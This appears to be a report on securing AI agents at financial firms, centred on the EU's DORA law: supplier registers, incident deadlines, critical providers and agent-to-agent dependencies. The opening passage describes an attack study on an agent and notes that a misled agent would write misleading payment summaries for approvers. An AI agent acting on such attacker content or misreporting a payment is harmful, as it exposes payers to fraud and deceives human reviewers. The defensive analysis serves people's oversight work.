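Technical experience didn't seem to help participants notice the attack. With only the initial notice, technical professionals noticed it 6.8% of the time and other participants 9.6%. Li and colleagues call this an "expert's paradox", but a gap this small could easily be due to chance. Participants who missed the attack often trusted the agent more after seeing reminders or alerts. Some took the warnings as a sign that the system was protecting them.

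The approval screen should therefore make the important facts easy to check. For a €12,000 payment, the invoice company could show the requested amount and account next to the order and the registered account, taken directly from its databases. A summary by the payer would be much less useful, since a misled agent would write a misleading one. OpenAI recommends showing reviewers the proposed effect, the affected resource and the destination, not just the name of a familiar service. Software can reject any payment where the accounts differ, leaving the employee to judge what the databases don't show, such as whether the company wanted so many boxes.

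### How much of this is in use

Most of these designs are still at an early stage. The IETF text is a draft, and Liu and Yu's prototype has no procedure for replacing signing keys in normal operation. Before the September launch, NVIDIA described OpenShell as an early preview, and in October Vuksan described Sentry as still moving from a reference design to products companies can buy.

More than 100 partners joined NVIDIA's platform at its launch, according to Vuksan, whose company is among them. This indicates that many suppliers want their products to work with the platform, but not how many businesses run agents behind it, since a business can join long before it protects any workflows.

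Wei and Xiong cite a measurement of live MCP servers, which reflects actual practice more closely than owners' purchasing plans do. Many of those servers required no authentication. For those that handle private data or payments, authentication has to come before task tokens, because a token doesn't protect a server that accepts requests without one.

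## DORA: a law that makes financial firms map their suppliers

The invoice company can largely decide how carefully to track the suppliers its agents depend on, but a bank in the European Union has less choice. The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which the European Union adopted in 2022 and has applied since 17 January 2025, requires financial firms to record their technology suppliers, put certain terms into contracts, report serious incidents and inform affected clients.

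The law covers banks, payment companies, insurers, investment firms, trading venues and crypto exchanges authorised under EU law, among others. An authorised exchange would have to report a theft like the one at Binance. The law applies to companies such as Vercel and ServiceNow mainly as suppliers to financial firms.

DORA defines information and communication technology (ICT) services as digital and data services that a supplier provides on an ongoing basis. The definition doesn't single out AI agents, but a hosted language model or AI assistant easily qualifies, whether or not the bank pays for it.

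### Functions, contracts and subcontractors

The strictest rules apply to services that support a "critical or important function". A function qualifies if its disruption would materially impair the firm's financial performance, or the soundness or continuity of its services. It also qualifies if performing it badly would materially impair the firm's compliance with its licence or with financial law. This test is similar to the one for a mission-critical application, but it covers harm to the firm and its services, not to outsiders.

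The label "critical or important" applies to the function, not to the software that supports it. An agent that drafts marketing emails probably supports no critical or important function. If the bank later lets the same agent release customers' payments, the stricter rules apply to it, even if the supplier and the model have not changed.

Each firm must keep a register of all its contracts for ICT services, marking those that support critical or important functions. It must also report on new contracts to its supervisor at least once a year and hand over the full register on request.

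DORA's second mapping requirement gets less attention. A firm must identify all its ICT assets, including any software in the systems it uses, and map the links and dependencies between them. It must also identify its connections to suppliers that support critical or important functions, and update these inventories periodically and after every major change. The register lists contracts, while the inventories cover systems and connections, so a dependency can easily appear in one and not the other.

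Before signing a contract, the firm must check that the supplier is suitable. The contract must state where the supplier will process data and how the firm gets its data back if the supplier goes out of business. The supplier must also agree to help with incidents, either free or at a cost fixed in advance.

For a critical or important function, the firm must also have the right to inspect and audit the supplier, and a tested plan for moving to another one. For an AI agent, the test should include running the agent on the replacement model before the firm needs to switch.

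The notice clause that DORA requires may be too narrow to cover credential theft. A supplier to a critical or important function has to report developments that might materially affect its ability to provide the service as agreed. But if someone steals a bank's access tokens from a supplier, as probably happened with the tokens of Context.ai's users, the supplier may still provide the service without disruption. A bank would do well to add an explicit duty to report stolen credentials.

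Where such a contract allows subcontracting, the bank must assess whether a long or complex chain of subcontractors would prevent it or its supervisor from monitoring the work. The European supervisors drafted a more detailed standard that included an article on monitoring the chain. They received a rejection letter on 24 February 2025, according to *Regulation EU 2022/2554*, a timeline by the compliance firm Grace GRC. In their reply, reproduced on a compliance page titled *DORA*, the supervisors explained that the European Commission wanted the article removed because it went beyond what the law had authorised them to specify. They accepted this in March. Banks must still assess the chain, but without what would have been the standard's most relevant guidance on how to keep monitoring it.

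### Incident reports and notice to clients

A firm must report "major" incidents to its supervisor. An incident is major if it has a high adverse impact on systems that support critical or important functions. To classify an incident, the firm considers the clients and transactions affected, how long it lasted, its geographical spread, any loss of data, the importance of the affected services and the cost.

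A separate technical standard, Commission Delegated Regulation 2025/301, sets the deadlines. The firm must send the first notice within four hours of classifying the incident as major, and normally within 24 hours of becoming aware of it. An intermediate report is due within 72 hours of the first notice, and a final report within a month of the intermediate one. If a bank's payment agents fail at 9:00 on Monday and staff classify the incident as major at 11:00, the bank has until 15:00 to notify its supervisor, even if nobody yet knows whether a software error or an attack caused the failure.

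The reporting deadlines start only when the bank becomes aware of the incident. OpenAI took at least 29 days to tell Services Australia about an intrusion it had already documented. If a supplier left a bank unaware of an incident for that long, the bank could still meet every deadline.

If a major incident affects clients' financial interests, the firm must inform those clients without undue delay and explain what it has done to limit the harm. This duty applies even if a supplier caused the failure. The firm can hire another company to file its reports to the supervisor, but it remains fully responsible for them.

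This duty would help a bank's customers more than it would help the indirect victims of the Vercel breach, many of whom had no particular company that owed them an explanation. But it protects only clients, and a landlord waiting for rent from a customer of the failed bank may not be one. DORA requires the bank to have a plan for informing the public "as appropriate", which leaves the bank considerable discretion. If a leak does not count as major, or does not affect clients' finances, DORA may not require the bank to notify them, though data protection law can require notice separately.

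### Supervision of nineteen suppliers

A bank can audit its own suppliers, but it has little power over a cloud provider that serves thousands of companies. DORA therefore lets three EU authorities designate suppliers as critical to the financial sector and supervise them directly. The authorities are the European Banking Authority (EBA), the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), and their counterpart for insurance and pensions.

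When deciding whether to designate a supplier as critical, the European Supervisory Authorities consider how badly its failure would affect the financial system, how important its customers are, how far firms rely on it for critical or important functions, and how hard it would be to replace. Reliance through a subcontractor counts too. ESMA's *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025) explains that the authorities began with the data in firms' registers and gave each supplier they proposed to designate a chance to respond.

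ESMA's *List of designated CTPPs* (2025) names 19 suppliers, grouped below by their main business.

| Main business | Designated suppliers |
|---|---|
| Cloud services and business software | Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, IBM, Microsoft, Oracle, SAP |
| Data centres | Equinix, InterXion |
| Networks | Colt, Deutsche Telekom, Orange |
| Technology consulting and operations | Accenture, Capgemini, Kyndryl, NTT DATA, Tata Consultancy Services |
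| Financial data and technology | Bloomberg, FIS, LSEG Data and Risk |

The list includes Google and Microsoft, which develop AI models as well as selling cloud services, but no company whose main business is AI models. Business Quarter's *European regulators consider direct AI supervision* (3 December 2026) still cites these 19 and notes that Anthropic and OpenAI are not among them. The day before, officials at a conference in Paris indicated that AI developers were likely to meet the criteria in future. Marc Andries, who directs the joint oversight, said AI companies had expressed interest in joining. Suppliers can apply for designation themselves, and the authorities then have six months to decide.

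A bank that uses an OpenAI model through Microsoft's cloud therefore depends on a supervised supplier, Microsoft, and an unsupervised one, OpenAI. Supervision of Microsoft could cover how it manages its dependence on OpenAI. The law firm Morgan Lewis (2025) suggests that the authorities may watch suppliers' suppliers more closely by examining the designated companies' subcontracting procedures.

The supervisor responsible for a supplier can demand information, investigate, inspect its premises and recommend changes. If the supplier refuses to provide information or allow an inspection, the supervisor can fine it up to 1% of its average daily worldwide turnover for each day it refuses, for at most six months. A supplier with an annual turnover of €36.5 billion could be fined up to €1 million a day and about €180 million in total, or 0.5% of its annual turnover.

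These fines do not apply to a supplier for simply ignoring a recommendation. The supplier has 60 days to accept the recommendation or explain why it won't, and the supervisor can publicly name a supplier whose explanation is inadequate. As a last resort, national authorities can order banks to suspend the service or end their contracts. But the supplier was designated partly because it is hard to replace, so such an order could disrupt the banks more than the weakness it was meant to fix. That risk, which DORA requires the authorities to weigh, makes them less likely to use the power.

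Once designated, a supplier from outside the EU must also set up a subsidiary there within 12 months if financial firms are to keep using it. The subsidiary gives supervisors a company in the EU to deal with, but *Risk managers question US reach of Dora third-party list* (Clancy and Pielichata, 2026) reports that control over cloud providers could still be limited. According to PayTechLaw's *European Supervisory Authorities publish list of critical ICT third‑party providers*, supervision was to begin in 2026 with only about 30 supervisors, fewer than two for each supplier.

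The list may also miss suppliers that matter in practice. Morgan Lewis notes that a global outage occurred on the day the list appeared, and that some suppliers not on it arguably meet the criteria. A-Team Insight, which covers technology in capital markets, found that the incidents most disruptive to those markets came from companies not on the list.

### How complete the registers are

In 2024, before DORA applied, the authorities ran a voluntary trial of the registers. PostTrade 360 reports that 1,039 firms took part and that 947 registers passed the technical checks needed for further analysis. Only 6.5% of those, about 62, passed all 116 data quality checks, according to ESMA (2024). Half of the others failed fewer than five.

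The pass rate makes the registers look worse than they were, because one error in a long file was enough to fail. The authorities had asked only for best efforts, and said the quality of the data was in line with their expectations. Linklaters, a law firm, notes that 86% of the errors were missing mandatory information, and that the authorities planned to apply the requirements more strictly once reporting became compulsory in 2025. The trial is therefore weak evidence about the registers firms keep now.

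The authorities later used registers to choose the 19 critical suppliers, so the data must have been good enough to show which suppliers many firms share. Even an imprecise register would show that banks use Microsoft, so this is only weak evidence that the data was precise.

A register could pass every check and still be incomplete. Automated checks can detect that an entry lacks the supplier's address, but they can't easily detect a supplier that the bank never entered. For AI agents, missing suppliers are the more serious problem, because a new supplier may arrive through an employee's browser or a software installer without anyone signing a contract.

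Suppliers cause a third of ICT failures, according to the authorities' first annual DORA report (Walker, 2026, *Third parties cause third of ICT failures, Dora report shows*).

### An unbought assistant, a hidden package and an unknown agent

Suppose an EU bank carefully follows DORA and uses agents to prepare customers' payments, which is a critical function. Three events could each add a dependency the bank did not plan. DORA does not discuss these cases, so the answers below rest on its definitions, which a supervisor or court could interpret differently.

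| Event | Would the contract register show it? | Would the inventories of systems and links show it? |
|---|---|---|
| An employee connects an AI assistant that nobody bought | Probably not | Yes, if the bank checks which applications its staff have authorised |
| An agent framework installs a gateway package | At most, it would show the framework's supplier | Yes, if the bank records indirect packages |
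| An agent calls another company's agent that it found at run time | Not unless the bank had a contract beforehand | Only afterwards, from the agent's logs |

If any of these leads to a major incident, the bank must report it and inform clients whose finances are affected. DORA does not impose these duties on the assistant's supplier, the package's developers or the other company unless they are financial firms themselves. An insurer whose agent failed, for example, would have the same duties for its own major incidents and clients.

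The first event resembles the unreviewed AI tool at Vercel. The employee who accepts the assistant's terms may have no authority to make a contract for the bank, so it is unclear whether the bank has one. Either way, the register is unlikely to list the assistant. But DORA also requires the bank to limit access to what approved functions need, and an assistant that can read a whole mailbox without anyone's approval would be hard to reconcile with that rule.

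Whether the bank would have to report a breach of that assistant depends on how far the intruder got. The incident might not be major if the intruder read only one mailbox, but it very probably would be if that mailbox contained a password that opened the payment system. As with Context.ai and Vercel, no contract would oblige the supplier to warn the bank.

The hidden package creates the same problem LiteLLM did for companies that had never chosen it. A free package usually comes with a licence but no contract for an ongoing service, so its developers may not count as a supplier for the register. But the package is still software in the bank's systems, so it is an ICT asset and belongs in the inventory. The bank could generate most of these entries automatically from lockfiles.

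DORA also requires the bank to record, test and approve software changes before deploying them. A build that automatically installs the newest version of every package would be hard to justify under this rule. A bank that followed the rule strictly would probably have avoided LiteLLM's poisoned releases. The approval process still has to be quick enough for urgent fixes.

DORA fits the third event worst. It is designed for a bank that investigates a supplier, negotiates a written contract and then begins using the service, but an agent that finds another company's agent through A2A can complete its business with that agent in seconds. A single call may not count as an ICT service, because the definition covers only services provided "on an ongoing basis". Repeated calls would fit the definition better, but by then the agent might have sent customers' data to a company that nobody at the bank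 had examined.

A bank could solve this by letting its agents choose only among companies it has already approved and signed contracts with. Its payment agents might choose between five approved fraud-checking services according to price and speed. This keeps some of the benefit of finding agents at run time, but the payment agents could not use a better service that appeared that morning. That restriction seems reasonable for customers' payments, while an agent that compares public exchange rates could have more freedom.

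### Contracts and live connections

DORA's register records contracts rather than the live connections that attackers use, so it cannot show what an agent can access or change. One contract with a cloud provider might cover 40 agents, each with different permissions. If somebody gave one of those agents a token that could delete the payment database, the contract's entry in the register would not change.

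The objection is correct about the register but overstated as a criticism of the law. The register is partly meant to show supervisors which suppliers many firms share, and contracts are a sensible way to find that out. DORA covers connections through the inventories. These can become outdated because a bank has to update them only periodically and after major changes, while an agent's permissions can change several times a day and each change may look minor.

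It makes more sense for each bank to keep a live map of its connections and for supervisors to test samples of it, for example by choosing an agent and asking the bank to list everything that agent can reach. Requiring every bank to send the live map to its supervisors would probably be a mistake, because supervisors could hardly examine so much data, and a thief who obtained it would know how to move through every bank's systems. DORA already lets supervisors request complete and current information about a bank's ICT risks.

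Supervisors ask about more than contracts. Constantin (2026), in *US and European regulators question banks about AI agents and cyber risks*, relays a Reuters report that regulators have been questioning banks about their AI agents, their use of Chinese-built models and their plans for recovering from cyberattacks.

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed amending DORA as part of the "Omnibus", a package of changes to EU digital laws. The law firm Osborne Clarke has published a version of DORA marked up with the proposed amendments. They would let firms report incidents under several laws through a single portal, which would save duplicate work but would not add missing suppliers to the register.

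Morrison Foerster's *EBA Publishes Updated Guidelines on Third-Party Risk Management* (2026) describes updated guidelines of 18 September that cover financial firms' suppliers of non-ICT services. If a bank's agent engages another company's agent to value a property, for example, the bank would first have to decide whether it was buying an ICT service, which DORA covers, or a valuation delivered through software, which the guidelines could cover.

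### Guidance and standards written for agents

Guidance written specifically for agents exists, but it is voluntary. The cybersecurity agencies of Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom published *Careful Adoption of Agentic AI Services* in spring 2026. CISA (2026), the US agency, introduced it by noting that organisations increasingly use agentic AI systems in mission-critical environments.

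According to the law firm Reed Smith, the guidance concentrates on systems of several agents, each with its own model, inputs, tools, permissions, outside data sources, memory and outputs. A bank would need to record nearly the same things about each agent in its DORA inventories. The guidance can therefore clarify some of what DORA leaves vague about agents, though only DORA is legally binding. Unless another law applies to it, a company outside finance has only the guidance, so no supervisor will ask to see its register and it has no four-hour deadline.

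The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is working on technical standards, which could help with connections between companies. NIST's *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation* describes the aim as agents that act securely for their users and work together across different systems. ANSI's *NIST Launches AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026) lists the three areas of work as industry-led standards, open-source protocols, and research on agents' security and identity.

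The work on identity is the most relevant to the agent found at run time. If companies adopted a common standard, the bank's software could verify which company was responsible for an agent before sending it anything, and refuse agents from companies that had no contract with the bank. The bank would still have to judge whether the company responsible for an agent was trustworthy.

NIST's initiative began with consultation. Pillsbury, a law firm, lists deadlines in March and April 2026 for commenting on agent security and identity and for joining sessions on obstacles to adopting AI, including in finance. It advises financial institutions to take part early because the resulting standards may influence what customers require of suppliers and what supervisors expect. A bank's suppliers could therefore find a voluntary standard hard to avoid.
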